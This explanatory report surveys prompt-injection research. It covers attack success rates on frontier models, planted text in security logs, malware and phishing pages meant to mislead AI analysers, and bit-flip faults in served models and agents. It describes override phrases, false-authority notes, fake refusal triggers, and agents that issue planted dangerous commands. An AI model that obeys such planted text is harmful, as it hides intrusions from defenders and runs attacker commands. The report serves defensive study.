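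Opus 5 clearly improved on Opus 4.8 in every column. The improvement in coding may be somewhat exaggerated, because Shade had practised on earlier models before attacking the newest ones.

Reasoning had no consistent effect. With reasoning on, attacks against Opus 4.8 succeeded less often in coding (7.0 per cent, down from 17.4) but more often in the browser (31.5 per cent, up from 17.8). It is therefore hard to guess how the ten models that ran without reasoning in the competition would have done with it.

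With Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on in its browser product, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 test scenarios. These safeguards check both what the model reads and what it is about to do. The sample is too small to support the suggestion in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* that the problem may be solved. If 2.3 per cent of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a test of 129 would still have about a 5 per cent chance of finding none of them.

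### Beam in its developer's tests and an outside test

Reflection AI, which released the open-weight model Beam in 2026, published results from two tests of its own and commissioned another from Gray Swan. Its own tests used one fixed message, disguised as coming from the user and planted in material such as an email. The attack succeeded in 3.1 per cent of 949 trials in one test and 3.6 per cent of 560 in the other.

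The same message had very different success rates on other open-weight models. In the two tests, it never worked on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but succeeded 43 and 45 per cent of the time on Inkling 1T. A low success rate can also mean that a model is bad at the tasks. Nemotron 3 Ultra had rates of 1.2 and 4.6 per cent, but in the second test it completed only 22 per cent of its ordinary tasks when not under attack.

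Gray Swan's test of Beam was much harder. Its Shade attacker had up to 200 attempts in each of 85 situations from coding and personal-assistant work. Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but Reflection AI acknowledges that a persistent search could find a working attack in most scenarios. Gray Swan had trained the attacker on Claude models, so one trained on Beam might do better. The 3 per cent in Reflection AI's own tests, which used a single fixed message, is therefore a poor guide to how often a determined attacker would succeed.

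### From one attempt to many

A small chance of success can become a large one if the attacker keeps trying. If every attempt has the same probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The probability that one attempt fails is (1 − p), so the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. For Opus 4.5's rate in the competition, p is 0.005, so 100 attempts give a 39 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995^100). At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5 per cent, ten attempts give a 59 per cent chance.

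In real tests, the increase is slower than the formula predicts, as the table shows. The Opus 4.5 results are for a set of strong attacks from Gray Swan, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The other rows come from the Opus 5 system card.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
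| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, arena attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, arena attacks | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14 scenarios) |

In the computer-use test, Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 in total. About 15 succeeded, all in the same scenario, where about one attempt in 13 worked. The average of 0.54 per cent therefore does not match the success rate in any scenario.

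Suppose attacks succeed 5 per cent of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the others. The average success rate is 0.5 per cent, the same as for Opus 4.5 in the competition. After 100 attempts in each scenario, an attacker will almost certainly have succeeded in the vulnerable one and failed in the rest, so the chance of success in a randomly chosen scenario is about 10 per cent. The formula gives 39 per cent. Attempts also tend to fail together when they are variations on the same idea.

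Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. A person who reads the agent's response can improve the next attempt, so the chance of success may rise over time, which the formula does not account for. In the competition, successes against some models came faster for a while, possibly because participants had found an effective approach and were reusing it.

How much this matters depends on whether an attacker can practise beforehand. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually don't know how an organisation has set up its agent, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. This argument is reasonable for a private system with unusual tools, but weaker for a product anyone can buy, because an attacker can practise on their own copy and send the victim only the finished attack.

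An attack that has already succeeded once is far more likely to work than an average attempt. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The competition's 0.5 per cent success rate for Opus 4.5 therefore better reflects how hard it is to find a working attack than the risk from one that has already been found.

The number of agents exposed to an attack also matters. A single injected prompt on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page. If it worked on only 0.5 per cent of 10,000 agents, it would still compromise about 50, and the attacker would not need to try any agent twice.

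### Injection in products already in use

Researchers have also demonstrated prompt injection outside artificial tests, in commercial products. Dziemian and colleagues cite two 2025 reports by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. One describes attacks on ChatGPT Operator, OpenAI's agent for using websites, and the other an attack on Devin, a coding agent, that could let an outsider run programs on the agent's machine and steal files. These demonstrations don't measure how often criminals use the method or how often it works.

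Developers have added safeguards around their models to counter prompt injection, as Anthropic did for its browser extension after releasing a preview version. Anthropic's own test gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. Without safeguards, 8.0 per cent of attacks against Opus 4.5 succeeded. The original safeguards reduced this only to 7.6 per cent, while the improved ones reduced it to 1.4 per cent.

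OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Schneier (2026) goes further in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* and calls prevention impossible in the general case, although he says developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks. A reader of his blog objected that the paper he linked to was about jailbreaks and did not prove his claim for prompt injection. The reader accepted that current models may always have some trouble telling trusted from untrusted text, but suggested a different architecture might avoid the problem.

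## What can planted text do to a language model that analyses security data?

Planted text can lead a model to call an intrusion harmless, leave it out of a report or refuse to analyse it. In a 2026 test on security logs, one kind of text hid 68 per cent of malicious entries from an undefended model, and another spoiled 96 per cent of its summaries. That model was small and old, and newer models vary widely in how well they resist planted text. Attackers have been putting such text into real malware since at least 2025.

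### How a SOC assistant works

*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) divides the work of a security operations center (SOC) into detection, analysis and response. Servers, firewalls and other systems keep logs. A central program, the SIEM (security information and event management) system, collects the logs, converts them to a common format and raises an alert when entries match a rule. Junior analysts then decide which alerts are real and pass the serious ones to more experienced colleagues. The junior analysts often get more alerts than they can check properly, which is the main reason for giving some of the work to a language model.

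*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) describes a common design for an assistant that analyses security data. The assistant retrieves a batch of log entries or alerts, puts them in the model's prompt and asks for a triage label (such as "benign" or "malicious"), a written summary or a recommended response. An analyst reads the answer and decides what to do next.

The table shows which parts of a log entry an outsider can write.

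| Part of a log entry | Who determines what it says |
|---|---|
| Time, server name, alert rule | The organisation's own systems |
| Requested web address, and any data sent with the request | Whoever sends the request |
| User agent (the browser's description of itself) | Whoever sends the request |
| Internet name in a lookup request | Whoever makes the lookup |
| User name at a failed login | Whoever tries to log in |

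An attacker can plant text in a server's logs just by attempting an intrusion, because the server records suspicious requests whether or not they succeed. If the text is in an email or a web page instead, the attacker still has to get someone to open it.

### The Watchtower test

Pandey and Bhujang generated artificial logs of attacks such as database break-ins, password guessing and suspicious scanning. They planted text in one field of each malicious entry that an outsider could control, then gave the entries to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They assumed an attacker who had no account on the system and knew that a language model would read the logs, but not how its prompt was worded.

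The tests used four kinds of planted text. A direct override tells the model to disregard its instructions. A false claim of authority looks like a note from a security manager who has already approved the entry. Imitated structure makes it seem that the log has ended and that someone has already reached a verdict of "harmless". An instruction that resembles encoded data is meant to confuse keyword filters.

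The model ran either with no defence or with one of three defences. "Labelled fields" puts tags around each field and tells the model that the contents are untrusted. The other two defences also label the fields, but one adds a filter that removes suspicious phrases, and the other restricts the output to a fixed set of answers. Each combination of planted text, defence and task used 120 malicious and 80 harmless entries. The table shows how often the two most effective kinds of planted text succeeded.

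| Task and planted text | No defence | Labelled fields | Labels and filter | Labels and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage label, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Triage label, imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Response, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
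| Response, imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

With 120 entries per cell, most of these rates have a margin of error of 7 to 9 percentage points, so small differences mean little.

The text that resembled encoded data did not work in any task, which suggests that the model rarely overlooked these attacks on its own. The planted text, rather than ordinary mistakes, therefore probably explains most of the failures in the table.

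Direct overrides never changed a triage label to "benign". Pandey and Bhujang point out that these phrases are well known and that safety training often targets them. But overrides spoiled 7 per cent of summaries without defences and 15 per cent with the filter. The filter may have removed the familiar phrase that made the attack recognisable while leaving enough of the instruction to affect the summary.

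### Why summaries were the weakest task

A triage label is a single decision, and clear signs of an attack can settle it. To write a summary, the model also has to decide what to include and how strongly to word it, which gives planted text more ways to influence the result. When Pandey and Bhujang planted text that imitated the log's structure and used no defence, no summaries had an explicit "benign" label, but 96 per cent left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nothing needed doing. A monitoring program that looked only for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these failures.

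Some of the gap between tasks comes from the scoring. A triage attack succeeded only if the model labelled the entry "benign", whereas a summary could fail in several ways. The scoring also seems inconsistent, because the paper's example of a spoiled summary states that the entry "has been classified as benign". The effect on summaries is clearly large, but the 96 per cent figure is less exact than the 68 per cent for labels.

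An analyst who reads only the summary can't see what the model left out, and may also miss errors in the summary itself. Help Net Security's *A single malware file can outweigh an entire AI dataset* (2026) describes a study in which security professionals using generative AI did no better than beginners without it and struggled to notice the tool's mistakes.

### How much the defences helped

The average success rate across all tasks and all four kinds of text fell from 26.6 per cent without defences to 11.8 per cent with fixed answers, the lowest of the four averages. These averages include the two kinds of text that rarely or never worked. For false authority and imitated structure alone, the average fell from about 50 per cent to 24 per cent with fixed answers and 22 per cent with the filter, so neither defence is clearly better. An attacker would also choose the most effective text for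 each task, which still succeeded against fixed answers on 33 per cent of labels, 38 per cent of summaries and 20 per cent of recommended responses.

False claims of authority changed 33 per cent of labels when the model was limited to fixed answers, compared with 15 per cent with labelled fields alone. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a model forced to choose between two labels is more likely to defer to the supposed manager, but their description of the method lists three labels, including "suspicious". Whatever the reason, limiting the model's output can't stop it from reading the planted text.

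The published tables don't give results for the harmless entries, so they don't show whether the defences caused more false alarms.

### A simulated analyst that predicted badly

Pandey and Bhujang also wrote a program that imitates an AI analyst without using a language model, so that others can test the software without paying for access to one. The program assigns successes and failures at rates based on earlier research. It predicted that direct overrides would hide 92 per cent of malicious entries from an undefended model, but the real figure was zero. The earlier research described models that still obeyed such commands.

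The program predicted the effect of imitated structure on undefended summaries almost exactly, at 95 per cent. Over all conditions, though, its predictions were off by an average of 30 percentage points for labels, 27 for summaries and 22 for responses. Predicting zero every time would have been off by only 13, 26 and 13 points. Relying on results from older models can therefore be worse than having no results, and this includes using the GPT-4o mini figures to judge a model from 2026.

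### Newer models and real products

Pandey and Bhujang tested one model on artificial logs, without tools or repeated attempts by the attacker. Real logging systems cut off and reformat some fields, which could make planted text less or more effective. None of the log analysis studies described here, including theirs, tested a commercial SOC assistant.

The closest test on 2026 models is *LogJack* (Shah, 2026), which covers agents that read cloud logs to diagnose faults and can run commands to fix them. Shah planted 32 texts in realistic log material, tried each five times on eight models and intercepted every command before it could run. The second column of the table shows how often the first dangerous command was the planted one, and the third shows the same rate when the agent was told to report its findings without fixing anything. The last column is for harmless logs.

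| Model | Issued the planted command | Same, when told only to report | Issued any dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

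The low rates in the third column are encouraging, since many SOC assistants only write reports. But Shah counted commands and did not check the reports for accuracy, so a model with a rate of zero might still have written a misleading summary.

A model that detected an attack could still issue dangerous commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the planted text in 72 per cent of trials and never issued the planted command, but it issued other dangerous commands in 19 per cent. It issued none on harmless logs, which suggests that the planted text still influenced it. The evidence of such influence is weaker for Claude Opus 4.6, which issued dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs as on logs with planted text.

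As with Pandey and Bhujang's overrides, the crudest text was the least effective. One obvious attack on GPT-4o failed all five times, but one that looked like a reference to company procedure succeeded all five times. Microsoft's separate filter caught one of the 32 texts and Google's caught none, although both detected the same texts outside a log.

*Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) describes *Sieve*, a system in which the model sees only sample lines and writes a program to search the full log. Planted text can influence the model directly only if it is in the sample, but it could then affect the program. The paper suggests that people review such programs before running them on critical logs.

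### Text found in real malware

Malware analysts increasingly use language models to explain what a suspicious file does. These tools extract text from the file, including comments that have no effect when the program runs, so the malware's author can plant text there for the model to read.

An early example, Skynet, turned up in June 2025. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes it as a prototype whose direct override failed against the models the company tried. A Check Point specialist told The Stack that the malware itself was poor.

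The method has since spread. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) reports that Cisco's threat research group, Talos, collected 84 samples from four malware families between January 2025 and July 2026. One of them, FRUITSHELL, gives an attacker remote control of a computer, but its code contains a false comment that it only calculates prime numbers. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment in nine other scripts by at least four actors. *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Talos traced one such text to an attack simulation instructor.

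Other attackers try to stop the model from reaching a verdict. A script that a Russia-aligned group used against Ukraine contains a request for help with a nuclear weapon, according to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety* (2026). The security company ESET believes the attackers wanted the model to refuse and stop reading before it reached the malicious code. *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the same trick in another campaign. Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* describes malware linked to North Korea that contains 38 fake system messages about memory faults, expired access and similar problems. The messages were apparently meant to make an AI tool stop its analysis.

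A malicious JavaScript package repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times to fill the limited space a model has for reading text. ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026) mentions this case and relays ESET's advice to treat a missing answer as a reason for further checks. A tool that treats "no answer" as "nothing found" would approve code that the model had refused to analyse.

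These reports show that attackers expect AI tools to read their files, but they give little evidence that the planted text works. In Talos's tests, the best techniques influenced the outcome in the attacker's favour about 35 per cent of the time. Schneier (2026) writes in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* that conventional checks, such as rules about a program's behaviour and searches for known patterns, still work on files with this kind of text. The main risk is to a service that lets a language model judge files alone or choose which files get any other check.

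### Laboratory tests on malware and source code

A believable explanation can mislead a model much more often than a command. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *ALIBI*, took 35 malicious Windows programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly identified and added text to each that falsely described it as a legitimate security product. Gemini then classified 30 of them as benign. It classified none as benign when the planted text was a direct override command instead.

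GPT-5.5 Pro rated 25 of the 35 programs as less than malicious, and Claude Opus 4.7 rated 15 that way, but neither model called any of them benign. A lower rating can still help an attacker, because analysts usually check files rated malicious first. These figures may overstate the effect, because Choi and colleagues chose the 35 programs by Gemini's original verdicts. The other two models may have rated some of them as suspicious even before the change.

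The false description was less convincing for Linux malware, much of which resembled programs that take over household devices. Gemini called 16 of 40 such files benign after the change, while GPT-5.5 Pro rated one file below malicious and Claude Opus 4.7 rated three below malicious. The description has to fit the file, so the same text will not work equally well on all malware.

Choi and colleagues then told Gemini to distrust any claims in a file about the file itself. The number of Windows programs it called benign fell from 29 of 35 to 15, which is still 43 per cent. The changes to the files also caused Windows Defender, a conventional scanner, to miss 10 of the 39 programs it had caught before. They attribute this to changes in the file's structure, not to the story. They did not run the altered programs, but argue that the malware still works because they left the executable code untouched.

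Fetterman argues that text aimed at a model is always detectable because it has to be readable. This is true of a known comment copied from one script to another, but not of a false product description. Legitimate programs contain product descriptions too, so finding one doesn't show whether it is false.

In March 2026, Cloudflare, which runs customers' programs on its network, found scripts containing thousands of lines of notices telling AI reviewers that the code was safe. For *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026), Cloudflare's researchers put similar notices into 100 scripts they knew to be malicious or abusive and tested seven unnamed models on them. Adding 20 notices cut the weakest model's detection rate from 90 to 67 per cent. With 1,000, some models became more suspicious, and one flagged 91 per cent of the scripts. The attackers Cloudflare had caught may therefore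 have made their scripts easier to detect by adding so many notices.

Cloudflare also reports that detection averaged only 53 per cent when the notices made up less than 1 per cent of a file. File size may explain some of that drop, because a few notices make up a tiny share of a large file. In files over 3 megabytes, the models detected only 12 to 18 per cent of malicious scripts, with or without notices. Surrounding malicious code with a large amount of harmless code can evidently reduce detection more than a false claim does.

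### Phishing pages and emails

A phishing page imitates a real company's login page to steal passwords. Its author can add text that a model reads but visitors don't see. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) created 2,000 such pages by placing 25 texts in eight locations on imitations of ten well-known brands' login pages. Without the added text, all four models they tested recognised every page as phishing.

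An attack counted as successful if the model called the page legitimate, refused to answer or gave an answer that the surrounding software could not read. The full defence marks the page's content as untrusted, gives the model a list of the brand's genuine addresses and checks the format of the answer.

| Model | Attack success, simple prompt | Attack success, detailed prompt | Attack success, full defence | Real sites wrongly flagged, full defence |
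|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% | 25.2% |

The defence almost eliminated successful attacks on GPT-5 and caused few false alarms. The improvement was less useful for Gemma, because the model also flagged a quarter of legitimate sites, up from 6.5 per cent with the simple prompt. Longer prompts are not always safer, since detailed instructions on how to inspect a page made Grok more vulnerable.

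The most effective text claimed that the page was part of a training exercise or research project. As in the malware tests, an innocent explanation like this worked better than an order. With the simple prompt, such explanations succeeded 58 per cent of the time on GPT-5 and 97 per cent on Grok.

Koide and colleagues also added text to copies of 25 real phishing pages. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 52.0 per cent of the time with the simple prompt and 8.9 per cent with the full defence. These rates are higher than those for the artificial pages, perhaps because the researchers used only three types of attack, including the most effective one. The researchers added the text themselves, so the test does not show how often phishers use this method.

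*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 detected phishing emails with over 90 per cent accuracy but were vulnerable to prompt injection. A model that classifies ordinary emails accurately may therefore still misclassify emails written to mislead it.

A model that reads images better can also be easier to attack. Koide and colleagues found that more capable models could read and follow text in tiny or nearly invisible lettering, which had less effect on models that read images poorly.

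## What happens when corrupted memory serves many users or runs an agent?

A single flipped bit in a shared system prompt can reach every user of a service, although most of the answers it changes may still be correct. In an agent, a damaged weight can cause an error in one step, which the agent sometimes detects and corrects. Researchers measured both effects in 2026 by flipping bits in software. They also found that damaged agents were, on average, no more likely to be tricked by planted text, although one fault made an agent much easier to trick.

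### How one flip reaches many users

vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes prefix caching as almost a free lunch, because it saves work and leaves the model's output unchanged. That is true only while the shared copy stays intact. vLLM matches cached blocks by their tokens. A flipped bit changes the stored numbers but not the tokens, so a damaged block still matches and the server keeps using it.

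The damage enters each answer through attention, which adds up the values of earlier tokens and gives each one a weight:

attention output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

If a bit flip damages a value stored for a token in a shared system prompt, every request with that prompt reads the damaged value, but only some of the answers change. A change of Δ in the value changes the attention output by a × Δ, where a is the share of attention the request gives that token. Suppose a sign flip turns 0.5 into −0.5, so Δ is −1. A request that gives the token 2 per cent of its attention gets an error of 0.02, while one that gives it 0.1 per cent gets an error of 0.001. Either error changes the answer only if two candidate tokens have nearly the same score.

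Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, flipped one bit at a time in the cached values of Qwen3-8B and compared its answers before and after. Their 2,400 trials covered all 16 bit positions of the BF16 format. Depending on the position, between 20 and 92 per cent of the requests that shared the prompt got a different answer. Most differences were small. For example, in one answer, the examples of names for an atom changed from "Hydrogen" and "Helium" to "Hydrogen" and "Oxygen". Only flips in the upper exponent bits, mainly the top one, produced nonsense.

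The damage affected only requests that shared the same system prompt. In 120 trials, a second group of requests with a different system prompt ran on the same server, and none of its answers changed. The effect also did not fade over 100 consecutive requests through a damaged block, where the last answers were about as likely to change as the first.

The number of people affected depends on how long a damaged block stays in the cache. vLLM discards the end of a finished request before its beginning, which helps keep system prompts cached. Yamamoto and Matsuura cite records from a large cloud provider in which 99 per cent of cached blocks were last used within 97 seconds, but blocks that held system prompts stayed in use for up to 20 hours. A service that receives one request per second would send 72,000 requests through a damaged block in that time.

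An operator can limit how many users a flip affects with a cache salt, an extra value that vLLM mixes into the fingerprint so that only requests with the same salt share a copy. vLLM's *Security* recommends salts for servers with several customers because, without them, an attacker can tell from response times whether someone else's prompt is in the cache. A separate salt for each customer would also confine a flip to that customer, but the server would have to process and store the same system prompt once for each of them.

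### How many of the changed answers are wrong

In *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, Yamamoto and Matsuura checked how many of the changed answers were wrong. They again ran Qwen3-8B in vLLM, with a shared system prompt of 96 tokens. They flipped one bit at a time, either the top mantissa bit or the sign bit, at 30 random places in the prompt's cached values. The model answered the same questions before and after each flip. Without a flip, the two sets of answers were identical, so the flips must have caused every difference.

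They defined two rates, both based on the questions that the model had answered correctly before the flip:

T = answers that changed ÷ previously correct answers

h = answers that became wrong ÷ previously correct answers

Dividing h by T gives the share of changed answers that were wrong. The table shows the results for the mantissa flip, with T and h converted to answers per 10,000.

| Task | Changed, per 10,000 previously correct | Wrong, per 10,000 previously correct (95% interval) | Wrong share of changes (h/T) |
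|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (Python programming) | 1,300 | 29 (0 to 80) | 0.023 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice reasoning) | 6,400 | 380 (290 to 490) | 0.060 |
| TriviaQA (short factual questions) | 53 | 31 (17 to 48) | 0.59 |

The sign flip gave almost the same results. In the programming test, counting every changed answer as harmful would overstate the harm more than fortyfold, but in the trivia test, more than half of the changed answers were wrong.

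A task can have a high wrong share even when few users get wrong answers. Trivia had by far the highest share, but its 31 wrong answers per 10,000 are close to the 29 for programming and far below the 380 for MMLU-Pro. Answer length probably explains much of this. A trivia answer is only a few words long, so a small error has few chances to change it, but a different word often means a different fact. An MMLU-Pro answer contains long reasoning whose wording can change in many places, and most of the alternatives lead to the same final letter.

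The programming figure is the least certain. All 20 harmful results came from just four problems, which is why the interval includes zero.

The scoring also affects the other two figures. In the trivia test, an automatic check marked some acceptable answers as wrong, such as "Tamar River" where it expected "Tamar". The researchers themselves judged the wrong share to be 0.47 instead of 0.59, which would lower the count from 31 to about 25 per 10,000. In the MMLU-Pro test, 303 of the 659 harmed responses lacked the marker that should close the final answer. A simple format check would catch those and leave about 205 undetected wrong answers per 10,000.

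In all these results, the server processed the request's own text after the flip, as it does with the first message of a conversation. When the server had cached the user's text before the flip, fewer tokens read the damaged block, and the trivia rate fell by about half, to 16 per 10,000. For MMLU-Pro, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

The service with 72,000 requests would give about 2,700 wrong answers in 20 hours at the MMLU-Pro rate and about 220 at the trivia rate, assuming the model would otherwise have answered every request correctly.

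### Why unreliable answers suffer most

Nearly all the harm occurred on questions that the model already answered inconsistently. To find these, Yamamoto and Matsuura had the undamaged model answer each question 16 times with random token sampling. They called a question fragile if at least one of the 16 answers was wrong.

Fragile questions made up half of the MMLU-Pro trials but accounted for 627 of the 659 harmful results. A flip made the answer wrong in 7.3 per cent of the trials with fragile questions, compared with 0.37 per cent of the others. In the trivia test, fragile questions made up 11 per cent of the trials and accounted for all the harmful results.

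Answers to the other MMLU-Pro questions also changed often, in 55 per cent of trials, but rarely became wrong. When a model can reliably solve a problem, a different word at the start of its reasoning usually leads to the same result. When it can't, the two most likely first words may begin different arguments, only one of which may end in the right answer, and a small error in a cached value can determine which one the model follows.

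The test misses some fragile questions. A model that answers a question correctly 95 per cent of the time has a 44 per cent chance (0.95^16) of getting all 16 answers right. Some of the harm on supposedly reliable questions may therefore have occurred on questions the model already occasionally got wrong.

Changing the batch can also alter an uncertain answer. On MMLU-Pro, it made 1.5 per cent of previously correct answers (150 per 10,000) wrong without any bit flip, compared with 380 per 10,000 for a flip. The 1.5 per cent estimate is rough because it rests on only about nine of the 605 questions.

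Ordinary variation between runs may make more answers wrong than a flip does. The researchers picked the 605 questions because the model had answered them correctly in an earlier run. In the runs that produced the figure of 380, the model answered only 572 of them correctly before the flip. The other 33 are 5.5 per cent of the questions, which is more than the 3.8 per cent that a flip then made wrong.

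This suggests that a flip mostly makes the model answer an uncertain question again, rather than making it worse at the subject. If the model gets a question right four times out of five, any disturbance that makes it start its reasoning differently may give a wrong answer about one time in five. Some flips presumably also turn wrong answers into right ones, but h covers only previously correct answers, so the fall in overall accuracy may well be smaller than h.

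A wrong answer is just as harmful to one user when another user gets a better one. These figures do not give the rate for any particular service, which depends on how many of its requests the model answers with low confidence. In a security operations center (SOC), verdicts on ambiguous alerts would probably be most at risk, although the study did not test security data.

The damage is also hard to notice because the wrong answers resemble the model's usual mistakes. Yamamoto and Matsuura therefore recommend checking the cached blocks with a checksum instead of watching the answers.

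A flip can also make a model break an operator's rule. The shared prompt told the model to decline requests for medical advice, and the researchers sent it 89 such requests. After 11 of the 30 mantissa flips, the model began at least one reply with the required refusal and then gave a medical opinion anyway. In one case it linked a stiff neck to the user's pillow or sleeping position. The model failed this way in only 12 of 2,670 trials, all on the same two requests, so the test shows that the failure is possible but gives little idea of how common it would be.

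### Is the attack practical?

Yamamoto and Matsuura reported the weakness to vLLM's maintainers on 8 April 2026 and proposed a patch that checks cached blocks. The maintainers declined it because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments.

The disagreement is more about where people run vLLM than about whether a flip would do damage. Yamamoto and Matsuura argue that the RTX A6000 and A4000 meet all the conditions for their attack. Researchers have flipped bits in the GDDR6 memory of both cards, neither card supports hardware partitions between customers, and cloud providers offer both with ECC off.

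The evidence that customers share GPUs is weaker than that for the other conditions. The information about cloud providers comes from Lin and colleagues, who did not say whether the providers' customers shared GPUs. A customer who rents a whole GPU has no other customer on it to attack. A vLLM server may have many customers without being exposed, because the attacker must run programs on the GPU, and most customers can only send text.

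Some organisations share such cards. OSG (2026) advises research computing sites to give priority to GPUs with several users, systems with GDDR6 cards and systems whose users can run any program. This advice shows that OSG takes the combination seriously, but it does not show that anyone runs a language model for the public on those machines.

Nobody has demonstrated the whole attack, though researchers have shown how to detect that a prompt is in the cache and how to flip bits in 16-bit numbers on a GPU. In *CacheTrap*, Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2025) report a physical bit flip in the short-lived cache of a single request. According to Yamamoto and Matsuura, nobody has yet demonstrated a flip in a block that many requests share.

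The maintainers also made their decision before GPUThor, which led NVIDIA to issue a security notice on 21 August, according to The Next Web. GPUThor produced far more flips on cards with ECC off, which strengthens the case for the patch. It changes less for operators with ECC on, because ECC still detected nearly all the errors it could not repair. Lin and colleagues found that the GPU stopped their program within 10 milliseconds of its using data that ECC had flagged. Users would therefore be much more likely to experience an outage than a wrong answer.

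An attacker who meets all the conditions may also prefer GPUBreach, which gives enough control over GPU memory that they don't have to rely on a single random change.

The researchers rate the flaw as moderately severe. They first scored it 1.8 on the standard 0-to-10 scale for software vulnerabilities, then raised the score to 5.3 because the attacker only needs to run a program on the card, without physical access to it, and because a flip in the top exponent bit can make the service useless for everyone with the same system prompt. If the attacker used only flips that leave the text readable, the score would be 2.5. Such an attacker can't choose which answers become wrong or what the wrong answers contain, and no single flip in the tests harmed more than 5.8 per cent of previously correct answers.

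The maintainers' view seems reasonable for a service that does not share its GPU, but it is harder to defend for a shared A6000 with ECC off. Accidental bit flips could do the same damage as an attack, though ECC would correct most of them where it is on.

### What a damaged weight does to an agent

Because an agent sees the results of its own actions, an error can either grow or come to light.

Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, tested this in 6,814 runs on 218 tasks. In more than 4,300 of the runs, they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen model weight. The weight stayed damaged for the whole run, while the tools and all other software worked normally.

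The study used two bit flips because error-correcting code (ECC) memory can repair one. ECC normally stops the program after a double flip, so the results apply best to GPUs without ECC or to errors that ECC misses.

The tasks came from three existing tests. In HomeBench, the model turns a request into commands for household devices in a single step. In AgentDojo, an agent uses tools over several steps and may encounter prompt injections. In Agentic Misalignment, the agent faces a situation where it can choose a harmful action. The main model was Qwen3.6-27B, and the researchers also ran Qwen3.8-27B and Granite 4.1 30B on AgentDojo and Agentic Misalignment.

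Two kinds of obvious error appeared in AgentDojo. In a malformed tool call, the agent requests a tool in a format the software can't process. In runaway output, which the researchers call a "token storm", the model repeats one token until it reaches the length limit.

| Model | Runaway output | Malformed tool calls | Recovery after a malformed call | Tasks completed, without and with faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
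| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.3% | 11.0% | 24.4% | 56.0% and 52.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.3% | 61.4% | 25.9% | 51.0% and 57.0% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 4.8% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 32.0% and 28.4% |

Agents sometimes recovered from malformed calls and completed the task. Some noticed that nothing had changed and issued a corrected call, while others found the mistake by comparing their call with the tool's description. Scoring only the first output would have counted all these runs as failures.

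No agent recovered from runaway output, partly because AgentDojo ends a run when the model's output contains no valid action. Letting the agent try again might rescue some of these runs, but the weight would still be damaged.

The malformed-call rates need some caution because the paper describes them in one place as a share of runs and in another as a share of all tool calls. The first description doesn't fit the other figures for Qwen3.8. If 61.4 per cent of its runs had contained a malformed call and only 25.9 per cent of those had recovered, at most 54.5 per cent of all runs could have succeeded, but the paper reports 57.0 per cent.

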